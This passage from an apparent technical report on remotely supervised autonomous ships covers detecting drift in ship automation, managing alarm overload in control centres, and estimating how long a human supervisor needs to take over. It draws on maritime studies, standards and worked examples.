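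An owner can raise the threshold until false alarms are rare again, but detection then takes longer. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (2021) shows this delay for a different chart. With the average interval between false alarms fixed at 200 samples, detection was slower at a correlation of 0.7 than at 0.1.

It is usually better to remove the effect of the weather before charting. From its first months of records, the owner of the coastal ship might find that, with a full cargo,

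expected error in metres = 5 + 0.25 × crosswind + 2 × cross-current

with both speeds in knots. An empty ship sits higher and catches more wind, so it needs its own formula. In a crosswind of 12 knots and a cross-current of 1 knot, the loaded ship should be 10 metres off its track on average. With 24 knots and 1.5 knots, it should be 14 metres off.

A reading of 14 metres matches the expected error in the stronger wind, so the ship is working normally in worse weather. In the lighter wind, the same reading is 4 metres too high, and if this continues, the system has probably become worse. The owner charts the difference between the measured and expected error, called the residual, instead of the error itself.

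The correction also makes the chart more sensitive. If it reduces the standard deviation from 4 metres to 2.67, the same 4-metre rise equals 1.5 standard deviations. With *k* at 2 metres and *h* lowered to 10, the SAS table gives detection in 5.7 hours and a false alarm every 57 days, provided the residuals are nearly independent.

But if the wind sensor starts to read low, the expected error will be too small and a healthy ship will appear to have drifted. The owner should leave out of the correction anything that the fault changes. Worn steering gear makes the rudder work harder, so a formula that included rudder movement might treat the extra error as normal.

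The formula also has to work on voyages that were not used to fit it. Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, tested fuel models on 3.88 million records, taken once a second on a Canadian icebreaker between August 2024 and June 2025. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. When they split the records at random, a model built from many decision trees scored 0.99, because almost every test record had a near-identical neighbour in the training data. The same model scored −0.36 when trained on earlier records and tested on later ones. Simple linear models did better on the later records, which is encouraging for formulas like the one above. A correction that fails in this way would produce large residuals on every new voyage, and the owner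 would mistake them for drift.

### Before and after an update

The owner knows the date of a software update, so they can compare the readings before and after it. With 100 independent hourly readings from each period, the two averages would typically differ by about 0.6 metres by chance, and a rise of 2 metres would stand out. If 80 per cent of each deviation from the average carries over to the next hour, 100 readings contain only about as much information as 11 independent ones. The typical chance difference is then 1.7 metres, and a week of poor weather could explain the whole rise.

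The owner can avoid much of this uncertainty by running the old and new versions on the same recorded voyages, since the weather and traffic are then identical. If the new version starts its turns two minutes later in the same encounters, the update is responsible. Because a replay leaves out other vessels' reactions, the owner still needs to monitor the new version during its first weeks at sea.

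An update may also change the measurement without changing the ship's behaviour. If the new version smooths the position data, the recorded cross-track error might fall from 10 metres to 9 while the ship steers exactly as before. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in a test installation, lists changes to data processing among the causes of drift. After such an update, the owner should reprocess the old recordings with the new software so that the baseline remains comparable with new data.

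### When the software has learned from examples

Learned software can drift because the data it receives changes or because the correct answer for a given input changes. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) distinguishes the two using probabilities, where *x* is the input and *y* is the correct output. The simplest kind of data drift changes *P*(*x*), how often each input occurs, but not *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability that each output is correct for a given input. Concept drift changes *P*(*y* | *x*).

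The covariate shift from day to night is data drift of this kind, and it affects the coastal ship's camera more in winter. Concept drift is easier to see in software that predicts where other vessels will go. Suppose a ferry has always turned west at a certain buoy, and the company changes its route so that it continues north. The ferry reaches the buoy at the same speed and on the same heading as before, but the correct prediction is now different.

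An out-of-distribution detector would miss the ferry's new route because the inputs look familiar, and it might flag dark images that the camera handles well. As *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) points out, not every shift in the data makes a model much worse. Changed inputs are therefore a reason for the owner to check whether performance has fallen.

To detect drift directly, the owner needs correct answers, called labels. Some are collected automatically. When the software predicts where the ferry will be in ten minutes, the ferry's own broadcast later gives the actual position. But a boat that the camera misses leaves no entry in the log, so somebody has to look for it in the images.

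Selecting which data to send ashore can make this worse. *Orbit-AWARE* (2026) describes the problem for satellites that select images on board because they cannot transmit them all. People on the ground may never see the images that the software rejected, so they cannot check those decisions. If the coastal ship sent only images in which its camera had found a boat, reviewers on shore would never see the images in which it had missed one.

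A random sample avoids this. Suppose reviewers examine 50 randomly chosen images of small boats each day, and the camera normally fails to detect the boat in 2 per cent of them. They will find about 30 misses a month. If the miss rate doubles, they will find about 60, far more than chance would explain. Reviewing this many images is a lot of work for one ship, but several ships with the same camera and software could share it.

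When labels are scarce, the owner can check whether the model's inputs have shifted and its behaviour has become inconsistent. *Orbit-AWARE* treats a model's reliability as questionable when both happen at the same time. On the coastal ship, darker images alone would call for little action, but there would be good reason to review recordings if the camera also began to miss more of the boats that the radar finds.

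### Twenty-one ships over four and a half years

Fuel use is useful for studying drift because a fuel meter measures actual use for every hour at sea, which can be compared with a model's predictions. Im and colleagues collected records from 20 bulk carriers and one oil tanker between January 2021 and July 2025. They averaged about 4 million readings into 130,369 three-hour records and trained a model to predict fuel use from the ship's size, speed, draught, cargo and weather.

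The researchers then tested what happens if nobody updates the model. They trained one version on records up to the middle of 2023 and left it unchanged. They retrained other versions every quarter, using either all earlier records or only the most recent ones. They tested each version on the following quarter's records, for nine quarters.

| Version of the model | Average error over nine quarters | Error in the first quarter | Error in the last quarter |
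|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen in mid-2023 | 14.7% | 14.9% | 16.2% |
| Retrained on all earlier records | 9.0% | 14.9% | 5.9% |
| Retrained on the latest four quarters | 8.8% | 13.4% | 5.5% |
| Retrained on the latest two quarters | 9.9% | 14.4% | 5.9% |

Im and colleagues conclude that fuel use changed in ways that the inputs did not fully capture, for example through hull fouling, maintenance and new operating patterns. New ships in the fleet do not explain the difference in error, because even on the 17 ships that the frozen model was trained on, its average error was 15.1 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for the version retrained on four quarters. More training data does not explain it either, since the four-quarter version was always trained on fewer records than the frozen one.

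The frozen model's error fell from 14.9 per cent in the first quarter to 12.4 per cent a year later, then rose to 16.2 per cent by the end, a less simple pattern than the averages suggest. Most of the gap between the frozen model and the retrained versions opened because the retrained versions improved. Recent records clearly helped, but the study does not show how much each cause contributed. It also divided records by calendar quarter, so a passage that crossed the boundary could supply both training and test data, which may have made the retrained versions look slightly better than they were.

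An owner who wants to detect fouling would have to set up the model differently. The researchers measured the size of each error but ignored its direction, which matters because a fouled hull pushes fuel use above the prediction. They also gave the model the number of days since the last hull cleaning. That is sensible for planning fuel, but the model can then include some fouling in its predictions, and a monitor would treat that amount as normal.

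### Baselines that absorb the drift

Retraining the model every quarter improves its predictions but can also hide the drift. A retrained model learns how much fuel the ship burns with the hull in its current condition, so the prediction error stays low while the hull gets dirtier.

The same thing happens with a CUSUM whose baseline moves. Suppose the coastal ship's cross-track error grows by 2 centimetres a day, and the owner uses the previous week's average as the baseline. That average lags by only about four days, so the ship never seems more than 8 centimetres worse than normal. After a year the error has risen from 10 metres to more than 17, and the chart has given little more than its usual false alarms.

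Fixing the baseline at the original 10 metres makes the drift visible. After 50 days the average is 11 metres. According to the SAS table, the chart then gives an alarm every 142 readings, or about every six days if the owner restarts it after each alarm. After 100 days the average is 12 metres and the alarms come every day and a half.

Moving the alarm threshold carries a similar risk. Abdul Razak and colleagues first chose a threshold that gave 5 per cent false alarms on recordings of the ships' normal signals. At least ten days later, the same threshold gave 20.9 per cent. They reset it using the first 4.7 hours of the new recordings. The new threshold gave 5.3 per cent false alarms and still caught 88.8 per cent of signals from unknown transmitters. But the method assumes that every signal in those 4.7 hours is genuine. If a false transmitter were active then, its signals would raise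 the threshold and make that transmitter harder to catch later.

A low false-alarm rate after such a reset can be misleading. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* tested a detector trained on 2015 data, with its threshold reset on 2017 data. On 2019 data, the detector kept its false-alarm rate but could no longer detect anomalies. The owner should therefore also test the detector against known faults, for example by replaying recordings of an earlier steering failure.

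The remedy is to keep a fixed reference from a period when the ship was known to be in good order. An updating model can still run beside it to predict fuel use or traffic. Shipping already uses this approach for hulls. *Ships and marine technology* (2016), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, deals with changes in the power a ship needs to move through the water at a given speed. Its default method corrects for wind, filters the data and compares an evaluation period with a defined reference period. The owner needs to know the size of the difference to decide when cleaning is worth the cost. According to *Ship Performance Monitoring using Machine-learning* (2021), earlier anomaly detectors could tell a clean hull from a fouled one but seemed unable to measure how far the fouling had grown.

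A fixed reference needs a record of the season, cargo, routes and software version it came from. If the owner collected it in summer, the first winter will look like drift unless the correction for weather works in winter too. After a repair or an approved update, the owner may need a second reference for the changed ship, but should keep the first.

The original reference is particularly useful when updates are frequent. If the owner accepts any update that lets the ship stray at most 3 per cent farther from its track than the previous version did, ten updates could each pass and together increase the error by 34 per cent (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). Also comparing each new version with the first would reveal the loss long before the tenth update, and could show that the ship needs renewed approval.

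## Alerts and the supervisor's attention

A monitor can report a failed radar within seconds, but the alert does no good if the supervisor is busy with another one or has learned to ignore alerts of that kind. The owner therefore has to decide which detections reach a person, in what form and how often.

Shipping rules use "alert" as the general word and "alarm" for an urgent alert. The process industry, which includes refineries and chemical works, calls every alert an alarm. The ship counts in this section also use "alarm" in this wider sense.

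### From detection to alert

Suppose a power converter on the coastal ship fails. The radar, a thruster and the camera's window washer lose power, and the monitors report three faults within a few seconds. Software then has to turn these reports into something a person can act on.

The first step is to group the alerts. IMO asks in Chapter 13 of its Code for no more than one alert for each situation that requires attention, where practicable. Here the supervisor should get a single alert about the converter, with the three faults listed underneath. To do this, the software needs data on how the ship is wired. If it combined all alerts that arrived within the same ten seconds, it might hide an unrelated fire alert.

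Early warnings can also produce duplicate alerts. IMO wants an alert both when a critical system is about to exceed its ODD and when it has done so. If the wind passes the warning value and later the limit, both events belong to one situation, so the software should raise the priority of the first alert instead of adding a second.

Priority depends on how serious the consequences are and how soon someone has to act. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024), a report for the ship classification society Lloyd's Register, describes how European rules for large aircraft set alert priority. A warning means the crew must know and respond immediately. A caution means they must know immediately but can respond later, and an advisory may need no response. The same fault can move up a level in a different phase of flight. On the coastal ship, a lost thruster might be an advisory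 in open water and a warning near the quay.

IMO wants an alert's sound to lead the operator to the station that controls the affected function and shows the cause. Only the operator in charge of that function should be able to silence or acknowledge the alert, although other stations may display it. The master should receive alerts at all times. A station that handles several ships should sort alerts by ship and let the operator pass one ship's alerts to another station. Faults in the ROC itself, such as a power failure, need alerts too.

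The conference paper *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025), which has the same title as the earlier report, reproduces a cruise ship captain's letter that shows what happens without such routing. The ship's chart alarms sounded on 12 displays at once, slightly out of sync. During arrivals, an alarm about leaving the planned corridor went off every 10 to 15 seconds, so loudly that the helmsman could not always hear orders.

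Acknowledging an alert records that someone has seen it, but not that anyone has understood it or acted on it. Silencing an alert stops the noise, but on some ships it can also block later warnings, which the crew may not intend. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues found that officers on one cruise ship often silenced alarms without acknowledging them. If the measured value then returned to normal and crossed its limit again, the alarm stayed quiet. A safer design for the coastal ship would let the silence expire after a short time.

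If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert, the software has to pass it to someone else. IMO's Chapter 13, which builds on its older standard for bridge alerts, sets no time limit for this, so the owner can start from the time budget when choosing one. In the example of the radar failure near a barge, the supervisor had 150 seconds and needed 120. If the alert goes to a second operator after 20 seconds, that person has 130 seconds left, which is barely enough. After a minute, only 90 seconds would remain, too few for the second operator to prevent the collision.

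Many process engineers would not rely on a person to respond when the radar fails near the barge. According to Schliemann-Haug, alarm designers typically want to give an operator ten minutes to respond, and specialists say they seldom accept an alarm that allows less than five. By that standard, the ship should start its fallback automatically and alert the supervisor that it has done so.

Under the process industry's main standard for safety systems, a designer may claim that an alarm and the operator's response together reduce a risk by a factor of ten at most, unless a much more demanding analysis supports a higher figure. The alarm must also be independent of the fault that caused the problem, so it cannot rely on a sensor whose failure it is meant to detect.

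### How many alarms one person can handle

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) estimates an operator's alarm workload with a simple formula, which Schliemann-Haug quotes:

*W* = *R* × *T*

*R* is the average rate of alarms and *T* is the average time each one takes. If alarms arrive once a minute and take 30 seconds each, they occupy half the operator's time.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published benchmarks for *R* in the process industry in its standard IEC 62682. The figures below come from the 2014 edition, which the IEC revised in 2022. The benchmarks apply to one operator's console and require at least 30 days of data. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues compared them with alarm logs from 11 ships, mainly ferries, cruise ships and tankers.

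| Measure | IEC benchmark | Measured in ships' machinery alarm systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | About 144 is very likely acceptable, about 288 is the most a person can manage | About 1,850 to 2,500 on three cruise ships |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | 21 to 4,691 on the 11 ships |
| Share of all alarms that come from the ten most frequent | 1 to 5% | 12 to 90% on the 11 ships |

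Some ships did much better than the cruise ships, and two ferries met the benchmark for the average rate. No ship met either of the other two benchmarks. According to Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload*, fewer than half of the ships kept below 30 alarms an hour. The IEC benchmark allows a console to exceed that level in only about one hour in a hundred.

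People can underestimate how many alarms they receive. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) gives an average of 105 alarms an hour for one large cruise ship, where the engineering officers had estimated 22. If each alarm took 30 seconds, 105 of them would take up more than 52 minutes of every hour, so the engineers cannot have been giving most of them any real thought.

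The researchers also counted 163 alarms on the bridge of a cruise ship in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 61 an hour, as it passed through the Strait of Gibraltar on a calm night. The IEC's benchmark is 6 an hour, with 12 as the most a person can manage. When asked afterwards, the officers guessed that there had been 50 to 70 alarms in total. They had navigated mainly by looking out of the windows, which a supervisor on shore can't do, and had paid less attention to the displays that produced most of the alarms.

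These figures need careful interpretation because IEC wrote its benchmarks for control rooms that are always staffed, whereas engineers on many ships leave the control room unattended for hours. Cruise ships also carry equipment that cargo ships lack, such as the spa pool treatment plant that produced about 97,000 alarms in a year on one ship. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately chose ships with good safety performance, so ordinary ships may be worse.

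A few faults cause much of the alarm load, which makes it easier to reduce. On one cruise ship, a researcher and the crew spent seven days on the ten most frequent alarms and dealt with six, which had accounted for 21 per cent of all alarms in the previous six months. The owner later dealt with the other four, which had accounted for another 27 per cent. One pair of low-temperature alarms came from two valves installed the wrong way round, so the controllers did the opposite of what they should. Lowering the alarm limit would have reduced the number of alarms without correcting the valves.

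Some of the other repairs were as simple as topping up a tank, but a ship with nobody on board has to wait until the next port even for those. Until then, the supervisor needs to be able to set the repeated alert aside in a way that colleagues can see and that expires automatically.

The benchmarks apply to each console, however many ships it covers. A supervisor with three ships would reach the acceptable level of 144 alarms a day if each ship produced 48. Eight monitors like the one in an earlier example, which gave a seemingly tolerable 14 false alerts a day, would together produce about 115 on one ship, leaving little room for real alerts or a second ship.

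### Alarm floods

An average alarm rate does not show the worst periods. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than anyone can deal with them, and engineers often define a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The highest figure in the table, 4,691 in ten minutes, is almost eight a second. During an accident at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, alarms arrived every two or three seconds for hours and hindered the operators' attempts to intervene.

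Schliemann-Haug and colleagues asked 65 officers on 15 ships how often they had to accept alarms without time to read them during a major fault or a demanding operation. In engine control rooms, 38 per cent answered "always", compared with 19 per cent on the bridge. Only about 15 per cent of all officers answered "never". A bridge officer said, "You have to decide between the alarm list and keeping the ship safe." On one ship, two engineers had to stop all other work to acknowledge alarms, mainly to stop the noise so they could think.

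A flood of alarms can also hide the most important information. When safety systems shut down machinery correctly, each shutdown sets off further alarms, so the operator has little chance of noticing the one system that should have shut down but did not.

The cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost all power in a storm off Norway in March 2019, with 1,373 people on board. *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) describes the hours before. Between five and nine in the morning, the four diesel generators set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil levels. Each alarm cleared within seconds, probably because the oil was moving as the ship rolled. Early that afternoon the generators began to shut down automatically to prevent damage, and at 13:58 the ship blacked out and drifted towards the rocks. According to the official investigation, which Schliemann-Haug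 and colleagues quote, about 1,000 alarms went off in the first ten seconds after the blackout.

The 18 morning alarms were probably more useful than the thousand that followed, because the engineers still had time to add oil. Porathe presumes that they did not realise the alarms could precede a sudden shutdown. Under IMO's principles, an alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and choose a response. A grouped alert might have shown the engineers that the oil was low in all four generators and that heavier rolling could stop them all.

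Designers can prevent some alarm floods before a ship is built. They examine each proposed alarm and keep it only if it has a purpose, a defined response and enough time for that response. The process industry calls this rationalisation. Many alarms on ships would fail this test. The 65 officers said that only 29 per cent of their ten most typical alarms required any action. In a British survey of 96 plant operators in the late 1990s, the figure was 26 per cent.

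Schliemann-Haug and colleagues describe a three-month comparison of two pairs of manufacturing units. The older units, which had little or no rationalisation, had two to three times as many floods as the newer ones, even though the newer units had more monitored signals and one plant shutdown. The units also differed in age and equipment, so rationalisation may not explain the whole gap.

### Why attention fades when the automation works

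Reducing the number of alarms does not guarantee that a supervisor will be ready for the next one. On a quiet ship, hours in which nothing happens may leave the supervisor unprepared.

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how well people keep watch over long periods in the 1940s, after concerns that radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in regular steps, and had to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed noticeably more of these double jumps after the first half hour, although the task had not become harder. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

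A related problem, complacency, arises when people have good reason to trust a machine. In an experiment published in 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people track a target and manage fuel by hand while an automated system monitored engine gauges. The participants were much worse at catching the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. This complacency did not appear when the gauges were their only task. A supervisor who has other work to do and whose automation behaves the same way every day therefore meets both conditions under which complacency appeared.

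The supervisor may also lose situation awareness, the knowledge of what is around the ship, what it means and what will happen next. *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships* (Porathe, 2022) cites a 1995 study in which Endsley and Kiris gave people navigation decisions to make with help from an expert system that later failed. The more the participants had left to the system, the less well they understood the situation and the longer they took to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because the participants had been receiving decisions passively instead of working them out.

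All three experiments used laboratory tasks that lasted hours at most, so they cannot show how quickly a trained mariner in a ROC would respond after months of quiet watches. People in the industry expect similar problems. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026), a study of ferries and control centres, drew on 44 maritime professionals, who often named boredom and wandering attention as risks of remote monitoring. Engineers also said that on board they noticed unusual sounds and smells before any alarm sounded, and they would lose both cues on shore.

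Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* describes the underlying difficulty. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with the hardest ones. Because the automation does the routine work, the operator also loses the practice that made those hard tasks manageable. Better automation makes that practice rarer still. If the coastal ship needs help twice in every 100 hours, a supervisor who works eight-hour shifts practises about once every six shifts. If an improvement cuts that to once in 500 hours, the supervisor waits more than 60 shifts and then faces a situation that even the improved software could not handle.

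Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, apply a similar argument to warships. They advise designers to avoid, if possible, requiring an operator to take over a normally automated task at short notice. They offer no data, and a slow cargo ship that can stop and hold its position is more forgiving than a warship under attack. Their discussion of cars suggests a partial answer for ships. A driver can prepare to take over as the car approaches the end of the area in which it can drive itself. A ship could likewise hand over control at a fixed point before every port approach, which would also give its supervisor regular practice.

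### Designs that help a person catch up

Porathe proposes a display for a supervisor who has just come to the desk in response to an alert. Its layout is always the same, so the supervisor knows where to look. In his example, another vessel is approaching from the left and should give way but has not. An icon shows the type of vessel and how it would look from the bridge. A countdown shows that the automation will turn the ship in 36 seconds, and symbols show the light, visibility, wind and current. A short text states the problem, the collision rule that applies and the planned action.

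The supervisor can approve the action at once, choose an alternative or take control. If nobody responds, the automation carries out its plan, and it never hands control to someone who isn't ready.

On the coastal ship, such a display might replace "Radar fault" with "Radar failed, camera blinded by rain. Ship cannot detect traffic. Barge about 1,660 metres ahead. Turn within 150 seconds." The supervisor would still have to check this information, but would not need to search several screens for it. Man and Persson visited one ROC with up to 13 screens at a workstation.

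The display helps only if the automation has detected the problem. If the camera and radar both miss a small boat, nothing appears. If the software mistakes a tug and its tow for two separate vessels, the display may present a convincing but wrong explanation. Porathe acknowledges that the automation will not always interpret a situation correctly. His display is also still a proposal. He called the 2022 version a first sketch, and neither of his papers reports a test with operators.

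Another approach is to give supervisors regular work with each ship. In MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned ships that ran from 2012 to 2015, Porathe and his colleagues planned for each operator to look after six ships on the open ocean and spend ten minutes of every hour checking each ship's main readings. That schedule fills the whole hour and leaves no time for a break. The checks could keep the operator familiar with each ship, but every ship would go 50 minutes without one, so they could not replace a monitor that detects a radar failure.

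IMO also wants watchkeeping duties that keep operators attentive, but it does not specify which ones. The engine-gauge experiment is a reason to choose them carefully. Checking the ship's position against a second source keeps the supervisor thinking about the ship, whereas filling in a maintenance report may only take attention away from it.

Of these approaches, removing unnecessary alarms has the most practical evidence, because crews have tried it on working ships. Besides the trial described above, Lloyd's Register reports a 32 per cent reduction in alarms within seven days on another cruise ship. These trials counted alarms but did not measure whether officers responded faster to the ones that remained.

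### Why a more sensitive monitor can slow the response

An owner can lower the detection threshold to get earlier alerts about real problems, but the monitor will also give more false alerts, and people adapt to them. Engineers on one hybrid ferry told Man and Persson that nearly half of their alarms were false, mainly because of faulty battery sensors. During one observed cruise ship departure, an officer silenced 34 of 42 alarms as repeated, irrelevant or illogical, according to Lloyd's Register. If most alerts of a certain type need no action, it is reasonable to finish another task before checking the next one, but this habit delays the response when an alert is real.

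A slower response can therefore cancel out the time gained by earlier detection. In the barge example, the ship has 240 seconds before it must turn. Suppose a lower threshold shortens the detection delay, but the extra false alerts make the supervisor slower to respond. The second row is invented to illustrate this.

| Threshold | Detection delay | Takeover time | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
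| Original | 90 seconds | 120 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Lower | 60 seconds | 170 seconds | 10 seconds |

A test of the monitor alone would show its 30-second improvement, but not that the whole arrangement has become 20 seconds slower.

To find out whether this is happening, the owner needs two measures for each type of alert. The response rate is the share of alerts that the supervisor responds to within the time budget. The response time runs from the alert to the first useful step, such as opening the details, checking a camera or giving the ship a command. The owner should include unanswered alerts, because leaving them out would make the average response look faster as the supervisor ignored more of them.

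Acknowledgement is a poor substitute for either measure. In one set of recordings from a cruise ship's bridge, officers acknowledged some alarms so quickly that the researchers could not tell which system had produced them. The following invented figures for the coastal ship illustrate how a fast acknowledgement can mislead.

| Alert | Alerts in a season | False | Typical time to acknowledge | Typical time to first useful step when real | Response rate when real |
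|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar lost | 12 | 2 | 6 seconds | 25 seconds | 10 of 10 |
| Camera visibility low | 400 | 380 | 2 seconds | 75 seconds | 14 of 20 |

The supervisor acknowledges the camera alert three times as fast as the radar alert but takes three times as long to act on it. Acknowledging the camera alert has become a reflex. The owner should look for the cause of the 380 false alerts before sending the supervisor for more training.

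Ten real radar failures are too few to give a reliable response rate, and most ships would have fewer. The ROC can add test alerts at times the supervisor does not know in advance, provided a second person watches the ship during the test. If the supervisor responds in time in 30 out of 30 independent tests, the rule used earlier for accident-free hours gives an upper limit of about 10 per cent for the share of such alerts that would not be answered in time. Tests on a quiet afternoon are weak evidence of how the supervisor would respond in a storm at four in the morning, so the owner should spread them across shifts and workloads. Running the same tests before and after a change of threshold would show whether an earlier alert also leads to earlier action.

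## Whether a person can take over in time

A supervisor may respond promptly to every test alert and still be too late for a real one if it leaves only a minute to act. The owner therefore has to compare how long a person needs with how long the situation allows. Published figures for the time needed range from under three seconds to several minutes, largely because researchers started and stopped timing at different points.

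### Five delays and one deadline

An alert may first have to wait while the supervisor finishes with another ship. The supervisor then has to notice it, understand the situation well enough to take control, decide what to do and start the manoeuvre. The time budget *B* has to exceed the sum of these delays:

*B* > *t*<sub>wait</sub> + *t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>understand</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>manoeuvre</sub>

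The first three terms make up the takeover time. The last term covers giving the order and the few seconds before the ship begins to respond. It leaves out the rest of the turn because the budget ends at the last moment when the turn can begin. The earlier barge example is slightly optimistic because it allows no time between the end of the takeover and the start of the turn.

Suppose the coastal ship meets a freighter head-on, with both ships travelling at 12 knots. The gap closes at 24 knots, or 0.4 nautical miles a minute, and the coastal ship must begin its turn when the two are 2 miles apart. An alert at 6 miles leaves 4 miles, or 10 minutes, before the turn. An alert at 3 miles leaves 1 mile, or 2.5 minutes. Halving the alert distance cuts the time available by three-quarters, because the turn must begin at 2 miles in either case.

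If the supervisor has no other ship to deal with, the response might take 2.5 minutes: 15 seconds to notice the alert, 105 to understand the situation and get control, 20 to decide and 10 to start the turn. After the alert at 6 miles, the ship turns with 7.5 minutes to spare. After the alert at 3 miles, it turns at the last possible moment, and a supervisor who was on the telephone for half a minute would turn it 0.2 miles too late.

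Rødseth and Wennersberg's condition for constrained autonomy, *T*<sub>DL</sub> > *T*<sub>MR</sub>, uses the same comparison. At 6 miles, the deadline *T*<sub>DL</sub> is 10 minutes if the freighter keeps its speed. If the freighter might speed up to 15 knots, the gap could close at 27 knots, so the guaranteed time is only 8.9 minutes.

The response time *T*<sub>MR</sub> ends when the operator is ready to act, so a designer has to add the time for deciding and starting the turn to *T*<sub>MR</sub>, or subtract it from *T*<sub>DL</sub>. If the designer did neither, the coastal ship would have 30 seconds less than calculated.

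The region in which a ship can safely sail unattended also depends on who will respond. Rødseth and Wennersberg give the example of a crew asleep on board at night, with nobody on watch ashore, who might need 20 minutes to respond. In the head-on encounter, the alert would then have to come when the other ship is 10 miles away. They think such a long deadline may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather, with a good long-range radar. Where the automation can still steer but cannot predict for how long, they put the operator in charge and require the operator's continuous attention.

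### How long mariners take

*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) treats an ordinary merchant ship as if it were autonomous. To a master resting in a cabin, the ship runs itself until the officer on watch calls for help. The researchers asked 47 masters in an online questionnaire how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions.

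The masters' answers averaged 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances. The longest answer for an emergency was 10 minutes. Nine masters gave 5 minutes, in which a container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles. More experienced masters did not give shorter times.

When the masters recalled their most stressful call, they reported taking 3.1 minutes on average and having 8.1 minutes available. The average margin was five minutes, but the averages don't show how many calls left little or no time to spare. The researchers acknowledge that the answers come from memory and from a small group of volunteers.

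The survey may overstate the takeover time in a ROC, because a remote operator at a desk doesn't have to walk to the bridge. It may also understate that time, because the masters had an officer on the bridge who could explain what was happening, while a person who takes over an unmanned ship has only the displays to rely on. The masters rated the officer's handover as effective in 27 of the 37 most stressful cases. They rated the bridge's messages and alarms as effective in only 18 cases and ineffective in 11.

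Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 gamers and navigators in a simulator. Each participant dealt with one critical event that the automation detected and handed over, and another that the participant had to detect. The researchers varied five factors:

- whether the participant was a gamer or a navigator
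- whether they had been monitoring passively for 5 or 30 minutes
- whether they supervised one vessel or three
- whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond
- whether they had a decision support system

Participants did worse with three vessels, with less time and without decision support. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall. The length of the monitoring period affected boredom but had only a minor effect on performance, though half an hour of monitoring is much shorter than a normal watch.

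In this experiment, shortening the time budget from 60 to 20 seconds made people perform worse. The researchers chose both budgets, so the experiment does not show how long a takeover takes. It had only 32 participants for the 32 possible combinations of its five factors, so it is weak evidence on how the factors interact, such as whether decision support could make up for two extra vessels.

Shyshova and colleagues measured takeovers on highly automated inland vessels. According to *Foundation models on the bridge*, their first results suggest that takeovers can be expected to take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. This is consistent with both Rødseth and Wennersberg's estimate of less than a minute and the two minutes assumed for the coastal ship, so it does not show which is more accurate.

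### Why car drivers seem so much faster

Car drivers appear to take over in a few seconds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on drivers who take back control from an automated car. They cite an analysis by Zhang and colleagues in which the mean takeover times of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

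Liang and colleagues define takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10 per cent. The driver is already sitting at the controls and can see the road, and the first input shows only that the driver has begun to act. The masters counted the time until they felt ready to make decisions, not just until their first response, which might have been getting out of the chair.

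The difference matters when a designer decides how early an alert should come. In the head-on encounter, the alert distance in nautical miles has to be at least

*D* = 2 + 0.4 × *R*

where *R* is the whole response in minutes. The table treats each published figure as if it were the whole response.

| Response time | Where the figure comes from | Alert needed at |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds | Average for car drivers | 2.02 miles |
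| 20 seconds | Lower end for inland vessels | 2.13 miles |
| 1 minute | Upper end of Rødseth and Wennersberg's estimate for a control centre | 2.4 miles |
| 2.5 minutes | The supervisor in this example | 3.0 miles |
| 2.9 minutes | Masters' average in an emergency | 3.2 miles |
| 10 minutes | Slowest master in an emergency | 6.0 miles |
| 20 minutes | Crew asleep on board | 10.0 miles |

A designer who used the figure for car drivers would set the alert at just over 2 miles. By the time the supervisor in the example began the turn, the ships would be only about 1 mile apart.

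Some findings about cars are still useful for ships. For example, most drivers respond fairly quickly but a few take much longer, so Liang and colleagues warn against setting a time budget from the average. Suppose the owner of the coastal ship runs ten tests and measures takeover times of 45, 50, 55, 60, 60, 70, 75, 90, 130 and 265 seconds. The average is 90 seconds, but even with a budget of 120 seconds, the supervisor would have been too late in two of the ten tests.

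Rødseth and Wennersberg's condition uses the longest response time, which avoids this mistake but is hard to measure because the next test could always produce a longer one. The owner can instead choose a limit and test how often the supervisor exceeds it. By the rule used earlier for accident-free hours, showing that fewer than one response in a hundred is late would take about 300 independent tests without a late response.

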